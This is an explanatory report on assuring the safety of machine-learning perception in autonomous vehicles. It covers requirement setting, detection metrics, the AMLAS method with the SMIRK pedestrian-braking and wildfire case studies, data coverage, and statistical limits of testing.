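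The requirement allows a miss in 1 frame out of 5 because the network may not have enough computing power to find every object in all 30 frames a second. The component that receives the detections ignores changes lasting a single frame, which explains why an isolated miss is tolerable, but not why the limit is 1 in 5 rather than 1 in 10. A strength of the requirement is that it applies to the sequence of frames for each pedestrian. It therefore rules out missing every fifth pedestrian completely, which an average detection rate of 80% would allow.

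### Using human vision as the reference

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) require that a change to an image should not affect the network's decisions if it does not affect human decisions. This lets them avoid choosing a tolerable crash rate.

To find out which changes people tolerate, researchers showed about 2,000 participants altered photographs for 0.2 seconds each and asked whether there was a car. They used eight alterations, including frost, blur and changes in brightness, chosen with a checklist of hazards for computer vision. A score from 0 to 1 measured how much each alteration degraded the image. For frost, human accuracy held steady up to a score of 0.84, so a network's accuracy must also hold steady up to that score. A second requirement is that the network keep giving the same answers, right or wrong, which can be checked without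 labelled images.

None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, though some came close. With added noise, the accuracy of ResNet50, a standard network, fell only from 99.5% to 99.1%.

The method gives developers a threshold they can defend with data, but meeting it does not show that a network is safe. The accuracy requirement compares a network's accuracy on altered images with its own accuracy on unaltered ones, so a poor network passes if the alterations make it no worse. In an illustration by Hu and colleagues, a network that is right on one image in three both before and after a change in brightness meets the requirement. Deciding whether a photograph contains a car is also much easier than locating a pedestrian from a moving vehicle. Developers would still need a requirement like Gauerhof's for ordinary conditions, and could use human data to decide how much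 frost or blur the network must handle.

### Why average scores make poor requirements

Paterson and colleagues derive a requirement for detecting stop signs. They start with a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, then consider how many signs the car will meet, how many frames it gets for each, and how far away it must start braking. They conclude that the detector must find a sign within 80 m in 95% of frames, but do not show the arithmetic behind the 95%. They then turn this and two other requirements, on false alarms and position, into one requirement, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90.

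Precision is the share of a network's detections that are real objects, and recall is the share of real objects that it detects. Average precision summarises the trade-off between them as the network's confidence threshold varies, and mAP is the mean of average precision over classes of object. A detector that finds 90% of stop signs without a false alarm, and never finds the rest, has an average precision of 0.90. It misses 10% of the signs, but the original demand allowed only 5%. Paterson and colleagues ask developers to show that the threshold satisfies the original demands, and here that check would fail.

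Averages also don't show which objects a network misses. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, 50 of them in the car's path, and the network misses 40. Its recall is 96% whether those 40 are all on distant pavements or all in front of the car. Accuracy is even less useful, because if only 1% of frames contain a pedestrian, a program that always outputs "no pedestrian" is 99% accurate. High precision doesn't protect pedestrians either, because developers can raise it by discarding uncertain detections.

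Mean average precision (mAP), a score for object detection, can fail to reflect delay at all. In *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025), researchers delayed otherwise perfect detections and, in a separate test, rotated the detected objects. The simulated car drove worse as each error grew, but mAP stayed at 100. When they moved objects farther from the car, mAP was 83.3, while a score designed to reflect the effect on planning was 24.7.

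Researchers have proposed several ways to weight errors by their importance:

- **Distance.** Detection benchmarks often measure the overlap between the predicted box and the true one. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, give more weight to the parts of an object nearest the car. For a truck centred 10 m away, one version gives a point at 8 m a weight of (10/8)² ≈ 1.6 and a point at 12 m a weight of 0.7. Failing to cover the near end of the truck therefore costs more.
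- **Danger and consequence.** *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) scores a system on whether it detects every potentially dangerous object, and how quickly. *EPSM* (2025) combines the criticality of an object with a model of how severe a collision would be, and also includes errors in lane detection. Both papers warn that a good score does not guarantee a safe vehicle.
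- **Effect on the planner.** Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, measure how much a perception error changes what the car would do. When their score disagreed with standard ones, people sided with theirs 79% of the time.

These scores are better candidates for a requirement, but they depend on new judgements. Somebody has to choose the exponent in the distance weighting or the model of injury. A planner-based score may also change when engineers replace the planner.

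### Do component scores predict how a car drives?

In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) put 16 detectors into a complete driving system in the CARLA simulator. The nuScenes Detection Score, which combines mean average precision with errors in position, size and other properties, predicted driving performance better than mean average precision alone did. They cautioned against relying only on planner-based scores.

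Liao and colleagues report that the correlation between detector scores and collision rates in simulation was 0.70 for mAP, 0.81 for the nuScenes score, and 0.93 after they added a measure of whether each predicted box covers the true object and is no farther away. When they trained a complete driving model with their distance weighting, its collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs, but general detection accuracy dropped slightly. They measured these two rates on recorded drives, where other road users cannot react to the car.

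Recent work gives reason for caution about evaluating planners on recorded traffic. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared scores from recorded traffic with scores from simulations in which the car's actions have consequences. Across seven methods, the distance between the planned path and a human driver's path had no statistically significant correlation with the simulated driving score (−0.36). Across eight methods, a combined score for safety, progress and comfort had a correlation of 0.90 with the simulated driving score. The correlation was 0.45 for the collision component alone and 0.83 for progress along the route.

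This doesn't mean that avoiding collisions is unimportant, because the simulated driving score also penalises slow driving, so a cautious planner loses points. The method with the best collision score came fifth of the eight in simulation, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its caution. All eight also had collision scores between 97.8 and 99.5, which leaves little variation to correlate with the driving score. For a safety case, crashes in simulation would be a more useful target than a score that combines crashes with slow driving.

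Other studies report less encouraging results than the 0.90 correlation. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.69 for its own best score in CARLA, and a lower one for the combined score Wang and colleagues studied. *iPad* (2025) compares 20 versions of a driving model saved at different points in training. Versions with better collision scores on recorded traffic tended to drive worse in simulation, possibly because recorded road users never react to the model's driving.

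Even a correlation of 0.93 would help developers only to pick the safer of two detectors. It would not give them a threshold, so both detectors could still be too dangerous to use.

### The objection that nobody agrees on the numbers

A requirement such as "miss no more than 1 frame in 5" arguably looks more scientific than it is, because no agreed method produces it. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues at Bosch and York found no consensus on how to demonstrate the performance of machine learning algorithms. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) reviewed test criteria, scenarios and reference data in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, and judged safety-aware perception testing to be an open issue.

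The definition of a miss is unsettled. *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (2023) shows that the definition depends on how annotators label objects, which area around the car counts as relevant to safety, and how closely a detection must match the label. Two teams could therefore test the same network on the same recordings and report different miss rates. The checklist is a way for teams to disclose these choices and does not prescribe them.

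Hawkins and colleagues reply, in effect, that somebody always had to make these judgements. Society left many of them to the driver or doctor, who decided case by case what was safe enough. When a network takes over the task, developers have to set the threshold at design time, in discussion with domain experts. Salay and colleagues' reply is more technical. They make the chain from crash rate to frame explicit, so a critic who thinks stopped cars are more common than assumed can change that number and see the effect. Developers without an agreed target can also work backwards from their network's measured errors to the risk they imply.

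Neither reply produces an agreed number, and a long calculation can make a guess look precise. Developers can at least test whether a requirement is adequate. Hawkins and colleagues describe two common ways to do so. Domain experts can review the requirements, or engineers can simulate a system that meets them and observe what happens in a set of operating scenarios. For the braking car, engineers could simulate one detector that misses 24% of frames at random and another that misses the same share by overlooking 24% of pedestrians completely. Both detectors meet the per-frame requirement, but the first would fail in about one encounter in 100,000 and the second in about one in four.

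## How does AMLAS build the case for one learned component?

Once developers have a measurable requirement, they must argue that a particular trained network meets it. AMLAS, the University of York's method for doing this, has six stages that run alongside ordinary development. Each stage ends with a GSN argument pattern, which developers fill in with the documents, data and test results from that stage. The completed patterns form the safety case for the component. Developers usually repeat stages, because after a failed test in the fifth they may need to collect more images in the third or rethink a requirement in the second.

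Hawkins and colleagues published the guidance in 2021. The same six researchers revised the last stage in their 2025 journal version (Paterson et al.), and the table follows that version.

| Stage | What the developers do | Main products | Claim | What they take for granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describe the component, the system and its surroundings, and allocate safety requirements to the component | Allocated safety requirements | G1.1 | The system-level analysis found the right requirements |
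| 2. Requirements | Turn these into measurable demands on the model, and validate them | ML safety requirements, validation results | G2.1 | Reviews or simulations caught any meaning lost in translation |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check three data sets | Data requirements, the data sets, a log of how the team made them | G3.1 | The description of the operating environment is complete |
| 4. Learning | Train candidate models, test them and choose one | Model, development log, internal test results | G4.1 | Good internal results will carry over to new data |
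| 5. Verification | Test the chosen model independently, and prove properties where possible | Verification results, justification of the verification data | G5.1 | The test platform behaves like the one in the vehicle |
| 6. Deployment | Record assumptions, check the hardware and software, test the integrated component | Assumptions log, platform validation report, integration test results | G6.1 | Monitoring will reveal any assumption that stops being true |

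Later stages of AMLAS test some of these assumptions, but no stage tests the first. Stage 5 checks whether the internal results carry over to new data, and Stage 6 checks the platform.

### A stop-sign detector, stage by stage

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with the stop-sign detector. In **Stage 1** they allocate three safety requirements to it. It must find a sign within 80 m in 95% of frames (SR1), report a sign that does not exist in fewer than 1% of frames (SR2), and place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position (SR3). None of these mentions a neural network, so they would apply equally to a detector without machine learning. The allocation also depends on the rest of the car. If the car also had a reliable map of stop signs to back up the camera, developers could set less strict requirements for the detector.

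**Stage 2** produces at least one performance requirement and one robustness requirement. The performance requirement here is the mean average precision of 0.90, which does not by itself guarantee SR1, as the previous section showed. The robustness requirement is to maintain this score across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. That gives 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations.

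In **Stage 3** the developers write requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. In the example, the car will drive in Britain but the images come from Germany. The developers remove signs that Britain does not use, train the people who label the images, and add synthetic images of heavy rain because there are too few real ones. Removing the foreign signs satisfies the relevance requirement, but the remaining images still show German roads, where most signs stand on the right.

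The developers train and tune models on the development data and compare finished candidates on the internal test data. A separate team collects the verification data and keeps it from the developers until they have chosen a model. If the developers knew which verification images the model failed on, they could add those images to the training set, which might fix those few cases without fixing the general weakness. The verification team deliberately includes many difficult but realistic cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and poor light.

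In **Stage 4** the developers choose YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, and start from weights already trained for an autonomous truck. Training is partly random, so they get many different models. Several meet the requirements, and they select one with a good trade-off between missed signs and false alarms. They record their reasons in the development log.

In **Stage 5**, the verification team increases simulated fog until the model fails. In an illustrative result, the model falls below the required score once the fog exceeds 0.5 on the simulator's scale. The team then has to show that fog in the operating environment stays below that level. It may add a formal proof, although the available tools cannot handle many industrial-size networks.

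In **Stage 6**, the team repeats the verification tests on the car's hardware, because the model in the car may differ from the one the team verified. The car's small computer needs a lighter software library, which stores the weights with less precision.

### The full chain of claims

Filled in for the stop-sign detector, the main argument looks like this:

- G1.1: The detector satisfies SR1, SR2 and SR3 in its defined environment.
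  - G2.1: The developed model satisfies them.
    - G2.3: The ML safety requirements are a valid translation of SR1, SR2 and SR3.
    - G2.2: The model satisfies the ML safety requirements.
      - G2.4: It satisfies each performance requirement.
        - G5.1: Verification shows this for a mean average precision of 0.90.
      - G2.5: It satisfies each robustness requirement.
        - G5.1: Verification shows this for rain, fog and the other conditions.
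  - G6.1: The deployed detector satisfies SR1, SR2 and SR3.
    - G6.2: Differences from the expected hardware or software do no harm.
    - G6.3: Integration tests show that the deployment is sufficient.
    - G6.4: Developers will manage any assumption that fails in service.

Each G5.1 needs test results, a formal proof or both, together with a claim (G5.2) that the verification was independent of development.

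G3.1, that the data are sufficient, and G4.1, that the model's development was sufficient, attach to G2.2 at assurance claim points instead of appearing in the tree. The argument about the hazard list in the braking example was attached in the same way. Good data and careful training give a reviewer more confidence in G2.2, but the verification results have to establish it. Hawkins and colleagues accept that data can make a safe model possible but cannot guarantee one. A team with two million well-labelled training images but no fog in its verification data would still have no direct evidence that its detector works in fog.

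### How the deployment stage changed

In the 2021 guidance, the developers integrated the model, tested the integration and completed the argument. They also kept an erroneous behaviour log, which listed the mistakes they expected from the model or its inputs. The argument had to show that the rest of the system would detect these mistakes and respond safely. For example, if a pedestrian disappears from the model's output for a few frames, the car can ignore the disappearance because people do not vanish. The developers tested the whole system in operational scenarios such as changing lanes or crossing a roundabout.

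The 2025 version replaces the log of expected mistakes with a log of deployment assumptions, which cover the computer, sensors, software libraries and the model's likely inputs. Developers check the actual platform against this log before they test the integration, and they repeat the stage for every update.

The new version also gives monitoring a larger role. Online monitoring compares the component's performance in use with its ML safety requirements and switches to another component or mode if the performance falls short. Offline monitoring looks for changes that make the requirements unsuitable. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer, already in clinical use, whose deployment revealed a hazard the designers had missed. The system could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the tissue on its map. The team then had to reconsider the hazard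 analysis behind Stage 1.

The revision makes it easier to see when a safety case is out of date, but the argument pattern no longer includes a claim that the system tolerates the model's expected mistakes. Paterson and colleagues leave that claim and whole-system testing to the wider safety process. A team that used only the 2025 version could complete every stage without showing that the car stays safe if the model misses a stop sign, so it would also need SACE or something similar.

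### SMIRK, a complete case for a simulated car

Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, their pedestrian braking system. They believe this was the first full application of AMLAS by people who had not developed it, although the York team gave them a workshop. The SMIRK team came from four companies, a research institute and a university in Sweden, and the project lasted two years. SMIRK runs only in a commercial driving simulator.

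Its ODD is narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. The road has no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

When the radar detects an object that the car would reach within 4 seconds, a YOLO network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a runtime monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and simple rules reject implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes only if the detection passes both checks, and it always brakes at full force.

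The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. It usually reconstructs unfamiliar images much less accurately than images like those in its training set. If the mean squared difference between the original and the reconstruction exceeds 0.004, SMIRK treats the object as out-of-distribution and does not brake for it.

Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. Missing a pedestrian is the more severe, but the driver can still brake. "Ghost braking", or braking hard for something that is not a pedestrian, can also kill, and the driver cannot prevent it. A strict limit on false positives is therefore important even in a system meant to protect pedestrians.

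The simulator's catalogue supplied eight human figures: six adults in casual or business clothes, a child and a construction worker. Each figure moved in 616 ways, with different speeds, angles and distances, which gave 8 × 616 = 4,928 pedestrian scenarios. Another 100 scenarios showed a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crossing the road. The team assigned whole figures and shapes to the three data sets:

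| Data set | Pedestrians | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Casual man, business-casual woman, businessman | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Casual woman, business-casual man | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Businesswoman, child, construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

This is a much better test than a random split of the images, which would have put almost identical frames of the same person into all three sets. But the 139,526 internal test images contain only two people, so they provide good evidence about angles and distances but very little about how people vary in appearance.

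### The detector failed without its monitor

The requirements apply to objects within 80 m, or 50 m for the limit on missed pedestrians. The arrows in this table show the effect of adding the monitor:

| Requirement | Limit | Internal test | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections per image | At least 93% | 96.0% → 95.9% | 96.1% → 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians per image | At most 7% | 0.28% → 0.31% | 0.18% → 3.2% |
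| False positives per image | At most 0.1% | 0.42% → 0.012% | 0.21% → 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.21% → 0.24% | 0.13% → 2.3% |

In the internal test, the detector alone produced 444 false positives in the 105,588 images within 80 m, over four times the limit. Most were cones and spheres that it mistook for pedestrians. The developers had set its confidence threshold to meet the limit on the development data, but the only shape in that data was a cylinder.

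The monitor reduced the 444 false positives to 13. It rejected every cone and sphere, and the 13 remaining images all contained a pedestrian, but the box fitted too poorly to count as correct. Adding the monitor caused only 20 more missed pedestrians in this test. The argument that SMIRK avoids ghost braking depends on the monitor, because the detector alone does not meet the requirement.

Engineers from a company that had taken no part in training the network then ran the independent verification on 208,884 new images. The monitor again rejected every simple shape and brought false positives below the limit. This time, however, it sharply increased the number of images with missed pedestrians within 50 m, from 165 to 2,927. That is still within the 7% limit, and Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements.

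Their breakdown by type of pedestrian makes this conclusion look weaker. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were of the construction worker, the only man in the verification data. The three pedestrians appear about equally often, so he must be in roughly 29,000 of the images within 50 m. SMIRK missed him in about 9% of those, which is above the limit. The limit formally applies only to all pedestrians together, but another requirement is that SMIRK identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. Borg and colleagues call children the most troublesome group, yet the miss rate for the child within 50 m was under 1%. The monitor's training data included nobody in work clothes, which probably explains why it rejected the construction worker.

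The monitor's mistakes can also persist, because once it has rejected an object, SMIRK treats that object as an anomaly whatever later frames show. If the monitor wrongly rejects a pedestrian before the car starts to brake, SMIRK will never brake for that person. The miss rate per frame does not reflect this, as with the pedestrian in the unusual costume.

The requirement on sequences is also stated inconsistently. Borg and colleagues first allow at most 1% of five-frame sequences to contain two or more misses, but they judge the test results against a limit of 3%. The verified system's result of 2.3% meets only the 3% limit.

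SMIRK can tolerate some of these misses because a human is driving and keeps control when the monitor rejects an object. However, Hawkins and colleagues advise developers who count on a human to allow for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. In a driverless car, nobody would be there to brake if the same monitor rejected the construction worker.

### Tests of the whole braking system

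For the system tests, Borg and colleagues varied the pedestrian's appearance, starting point, distance, speed and direction, and the car's speed, which allowed 2,430 combinations. With pairwise testing, they needed only 25 scenarios to cover every pair of values, such as a child and a fast car. Another 13 scenarios covered the simple shapes.

SMIRK started to brake at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the first of the two collisions, a pedestrian 20 m away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car hit the pedestrian at 15.99 m/s. In the second, the pedestrian started 15 m away, and braking cut the car's speed from 11 to 3.1 m/s before the impact. Both scenarios count as passes because the requirement is to start braking when a collision is imminent.

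The system never braked for a shape. It also passed when the team repeated all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in the numbers. The network took at most 52 milliseconds per image, within the required limit of 100.

These tests show that the parts work together, but they can't establish that the failure rate is low. Even if the 50 pedestrian runs had been a random sample, a perfect record would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%, at 95% confidence. Pairwise tests can also miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are present at once, such as when a construction worker is close to a fast car.

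SMIRK followed the 2021 guidance, so its safety case includes an erroneous behaviour log. One entry is that the monitor cannot reliably tell a cylinder from a pedestrian at close range, and the team switched the monitor off for objects less than 10 m away. Another concerns pedestrians at the edge of the image. The detector found 84% of them in the verification data, and 78% remained after the monitor rejected some detections.

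### What the SMIRK team learned

Borg and colleagues found that a simulator is a poor source of negative examples, which show a network what is not a pedestrian. A camera on a real road records bins, dogs, shadows and road signs, but in the simulator nothing appears unless somebody adds it, and only the scripted objects and the clouds moved. The team had to add cylinders to the training data before the detector could distinguish pedestrians from simple shapes. They consider how to specify negative examples for synthetic data an open question. SMIRK's low false-positive rate with five shapes on an empty road is therefore little evidence of how it would perform in real traffic.

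The object detection scores confused people on the project. SMIRK's tests compare the predicted box with the true one by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover, a measure called intersection over union. A result below 0.5 counts as a false positive. If the network draws a box around only the top 40% of a pedestrian, the result is 0.4, so the test records a false positive even though the car would be right to brake. The team began calling the car's mistakes "ghost braking" and kept "false positive" for the network's mistakes. They also had to count false positives per image, because an image contains no definite number of places where a detector correctly finds nothing.

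Choosing a model also involved a safety decision. During training, YOLO keeps the version that scores highest on a fitness function. By default, 90% of that function is the average score across increasingly strict overlap thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95, which rewards tightly fitting boxes. The team used only the score at 0.5, which was easier to explain to an assessor and put more weight on finding the pedestrian than on fitting the box tightly. They could have added terms for children or for particular distances but decided that simplicity mattered more.

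The team had to make a similar choice about the monitor's input. When given the whole camera image, the monitor detected nightfall and heavy fog but not a cone, because the background outweighed the difference the cone made. It worked best when given only the detected object, stretched to a standard shape.

The companies were so worried about liability that the team removed most records of who contributed what. Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens the work. An outside reviewer would normally want to know who produced each piece of evidence, particularly when the argument includes a claim that the verification was independent.

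### The wildfire detector

Another complete published example of AMLAS is the safety case for a satellite system that detects wildfires and raises an alert. Paterson and colleagues say the case centres on two hazards, missing a real fire and reporting a false one, which closely match SMIRK's missed pedestrians and ghost braking. Hawkins helped write both the wildfire case and the AMLAS guidance, so SMIRK is better evidence that engineers who did not develop AMLAS can apply it.

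The wildfire work was also a simulation, as Murray Ireland of Craft Prospect, a company involved in small satellite missions, confirms in the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. He says the company now uses AMLAS in other work on autonomous space technology. Neither example shows how well an AMLAS safety case holds up once a system is in service.

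### What AMLAS leaves to its users

A component's safety case can be complete and still rest on the wrong requirements. SMIRK's requirements, for instance, cover only upright pedestrians. They do not cover a person who has fallen in the road, and verification against them would not reveal the omission. AMLAS records the correctness of the system-level requirements as an assumption, A1.1, which the safety case for the whole vehicle has to justify.

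Users also have to supply the thresholds, because the numbers in the guidance are only illustrations. Borg and colleagues took SMIRK's 93% threshold from one of those illustrations. They checked that it was feasible and that the complete system worked in simulation, but they did not derive it from a tolerable rate of collisions. SMIRK's pass at 94.4% therefore does not show that a 93% threshold is safe enough.

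Many of the claims in AMLAS contain the word "sufficient", but the method does not define how much evidence is sufficient. The 2021 guidance also leaves two claims under verification undeveloped. One is that the test platform represents the real one, and the other is that any formal model represents the real network and its surroundings. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy offers a prototype tool that assembles the safety case automatically as engineers add evidence, but people still have to judge whether the evidence is good enough. Paterson and colleagues list open problems in choosing precise metrics, justifying data requirements and monitoring a system throughout its life.

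AMLAS is designed mainly for supervised learning that finishes before deployment. Researchers have also applied it to the AI Clinician, which uses reinforcement learning to recommend doses for patients with sepsis, and *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the AMLAS stages to reinforcement learning. Generative models, such as large language models, are outside the main focus of Paterson and colleagues. Some newer driving systems combine camera images with written instructions, and *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) points to difficulties in applying earlier assurance work to them.

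## When are the training and test data sufficient?

SMIRK's 208,884 verification images show only three people, so the size of a data set says little about whether it is sufficient. Developers who follow AMLAS argue that their data have four properties. For a pedestrian detector, the requirements might look like this:

| Property | Meaning | Example of a testable requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data match the car's sensors and surroundings | Every image comes from a camera mounted 1.3 to 1.5 m above a road of a type in the ODD |
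| Completeness | The data include all the conditions in the ODD | Each combination of light, weather and distance contains at least 500 different pedestrians |
| Balance | Each important group has enough examples | Children make up at least 20% of the pedestrians |
| Accuracy | The labels are correct | In a random audit of 3,000 labels, none is more than 10 cm from the pedestrian's true position |

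Data requirements can easily be too vague to check. In their stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues require images to be "sufficiently representative" of those from the car's camera, which nobody can check until someone sets a tolerance. Requirements for labels need the same precision. Hawkins and colleagues suggest recording a pedestrian's position as the edge of the body closest to the road, because otherwise two careful annotators could mark different points. They also describe a model for detecting acute kidney failure that doctors would use for both men and women, although 93.6% of the training data came from men. Requiring balance between the sexes would have exposed this before training.

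### Balanced data and representative data

The requirements can conflict. Paterson and colleagues ask for an equal number of examples of every sign in the Highway Code. To get closer to this, the team in their example merges the rare warning signs for different animals into one class and discards some of the plentiful speed-limit examples. Merging the animal signs probably does little harm. Discarding speed-limit examples is harder to defend, since confusing 30 mph with 60 is one of the failures they want to prevent. Equal numbers also don't reflect how often a car meets each sign on the road.

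*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives an example of how much the mix of classes in a test set can distort the measured accuracy. A classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Both testers did their work correctly, and either could have got 90.7% by weighting the accuracies for cats and dogs by how common each animal is in Germany.

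Weighting resolves much of the conflict for test data. A team can include a far higher proportion of children than the car will meet, measure the miss rate for children precisely, and then give them less weight when it calculates the overall miss rate. There is no equally simple remedy for training data, because the proportions affect what the network learns.

Completeness can also conflict with relevance. The synthetic images of heavy rain in the stop-sign example fill a gap in the data, but they may not look like what the car's camera would record.

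### From an operational design domain to a coverage figure

To measure completeness, developers divide each condition in the ODD into a few values and count how many combinations appear in the data. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines t-way coverage as

(combinations of t values that appear in the data) / (all valid combinations of t values).

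With t = 1 this counts single conditions, and with t = 2 it counts pairs. Hawkins and colleagues give an example with 43 road signs, 7 times of day, 7 kinds of weather and 8 levels of obstruction. The number of combinations grows quickly:

| What the measure counts | Number of combinations | Fewest images that could cover them all |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 65 | 43 |
| Pairs | 1,107 | 344 |
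| Triples | 7,315 | 2,408 |
| All four together | 16,856 | 16,856 |

A data set can have full single-value coverage even if every image of snow was taken at noon. Pairwise coverage would reveal that gap, but a data set with full pairwise coverage could still lack an image of a 40 mph sign half hidden in light rain early in the morning. *WM-Cov* (2026) combines single-value and pairwise coverage in one score for driving simulations, because failures often arise from a combination of context and behaviour. Even covering every combination of all four conditions may mean having only one image of each, which is far too few to estimate a failure rate. None of these measures covers a condition that nobody listed, such as graffiti on the sign.

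The percentage also depends on how finely developers divide the conditions. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) applies the method to a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. The paper uses narrower bins where a variable has more influence on safety, and sets the bin size for relative altitude slightly below the height of an Airbus A320. After it removed irrelevant states, such as aircraft moving apart, the data covered 2,001 of about 76,000 combinations, or 2.62%, down from 3.36%. A team could raise either figure without new data by widening the bins, so a reviewer needs the reasons for the bin sizes as well as the percentage. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also requires tests at both edges of each bin, since one test in the middle could miss a change in behaviour near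 the edge.

A different measure helps find conditions missing from the list. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two kinds of coverage that de Gelder and colleagues proposed. The first is the share of the ODD that appears in the recorded driving, and the second is the share of the recorded driving that fits the catalogue of scenarios. If the cars keep recording people on electric scooters and no scenario in the catalogue fits them, the second figure falls.

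### Weighting coverage by frequency

Counting every combination equally gives a blizzard at dawn the same weight as a cloudy afternoon. Developers can instead add up the probabilities of the combinations they have covered. If those combinations account for 99% of the car's encounters with pedestrians, the weighted coverage is 99%, however many rare combinations are missing.

Wiesbrock argues that tests of a learned component have to reflect how probable each combination of conditions is, and criticises combinatorial testing for ignoring this. These probabilities are difficult to find. In Wiesbrock's method, engineers specify how often single conditions occur and how they depend on each other, such as temperature on season, and an algorithm calculates the remaining probabilities. The engineers keep dividing the conditions into smaller classes until the failure rate is likely to be the same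 throughout each class. Wiesbrock admits that doing this systematically is hardly possible with realistic resources, but argues that a rough model is better than none.

Developers also need to check that the data match the model. The usual chi-squared test is too sensitive for large data sets. Suppose half of all encounters happen in sunshine, but in a set of a million samples the share is 50.2%. The test decisively rejects the match, although the difference hardly matters. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) reports this problem and uses Cramér's V instead, which rescales the same statistic to between 0 and 1. In the sunshine example it is 0.004, which indicates a negligible mismatch.

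Data with high weighted coverage can still omit the encounters that carry most of the risk. If the data cover 99% of encounters and the remaining 1% have a failure rate of 1%, those uncovered encounters alone contribute 10⁻⁴ to the overall failure rate, ten times the limit in the braking example.

### How much a clean test can show

Suppose a network fails on each independent sample with probability p. The probability of no failures in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

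p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a test of n samples would have had at least a 95% chance of revealing a failure. So 30,000 samples without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below about 10⁻⁴. To support the braking car's limit of 10⁻⁵ per encounter, the team would need 300,000 encounters without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the team would then need around 470,000 encounters.

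The samples must be independent and come from the conditions in which the car will drive. Video frames rarely are, because misses tend to persist from frame to frame. If the 30,000 samples are 300 frames from each of 100 scenes, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here m is the number of frames per scene, and ρ is the correlation between failures in two frames of the same scene.

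| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 7,519 | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 971 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

Even a correlation ρ of 0.01 makes the bound four times worse. The team can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because it has no clustering of failures to measure. Unless earlier tests provide an estimate, the cautious choice is to count scenes and claim only the 3% bound. Scenes can be correlated too, for example if the team filmed all 100 on one street in one afternoon.

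*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* likewise bases its confidence intervals on the effective sample size. It recommends 95% Wilson intervals, which have an upper limit of about 3.8/n_eff after a test with no failures. This is higher than 3/n_eff because the interval is two-sided.

### Label errors

A test compares the network's answers with labels, so it cannot measure a failure rate much lower than the error rate of the labels. If 0.1% of the labels in a set of 30,000 images are wrong, a perfect network will appear to fail about 30 times. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which three specialists set the labels by majority vote, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on new labels. One model's measured errors were 30% lower with the new labels.

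Developers usually notice this kind of error because they review the apparent failures and correct the bad labels, but they are less likely to notice when the annotator and the network make the same mistake. A pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van is hard for both to detect, and if both miss her, the test records a correct answer. Rechecking only the disagreements therefore makes the network look better than it is. The team also has to audit a random sample of the images where the network and the label agree. The 3/n rule also applies to this audit, so showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of those labels are wrong takes about 30,000 checks with no errors found.

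### Leakage between data sets

Leakage occurs when information from the test data influences training, or when the two sets share material that new data would not share. Shuffling the frames of a video and dividing them at random is the simplest way to cause it. Suppose a network makes no errors in scenes it has trained on and fails on 10% of frames in new scenes. If half the test frames come from training scenes, the test will show a failure rate of 5%. Splitting by scene avoids this, much as SMIRK's split by human figure did. Data for a real car may also need to be split by street or city.

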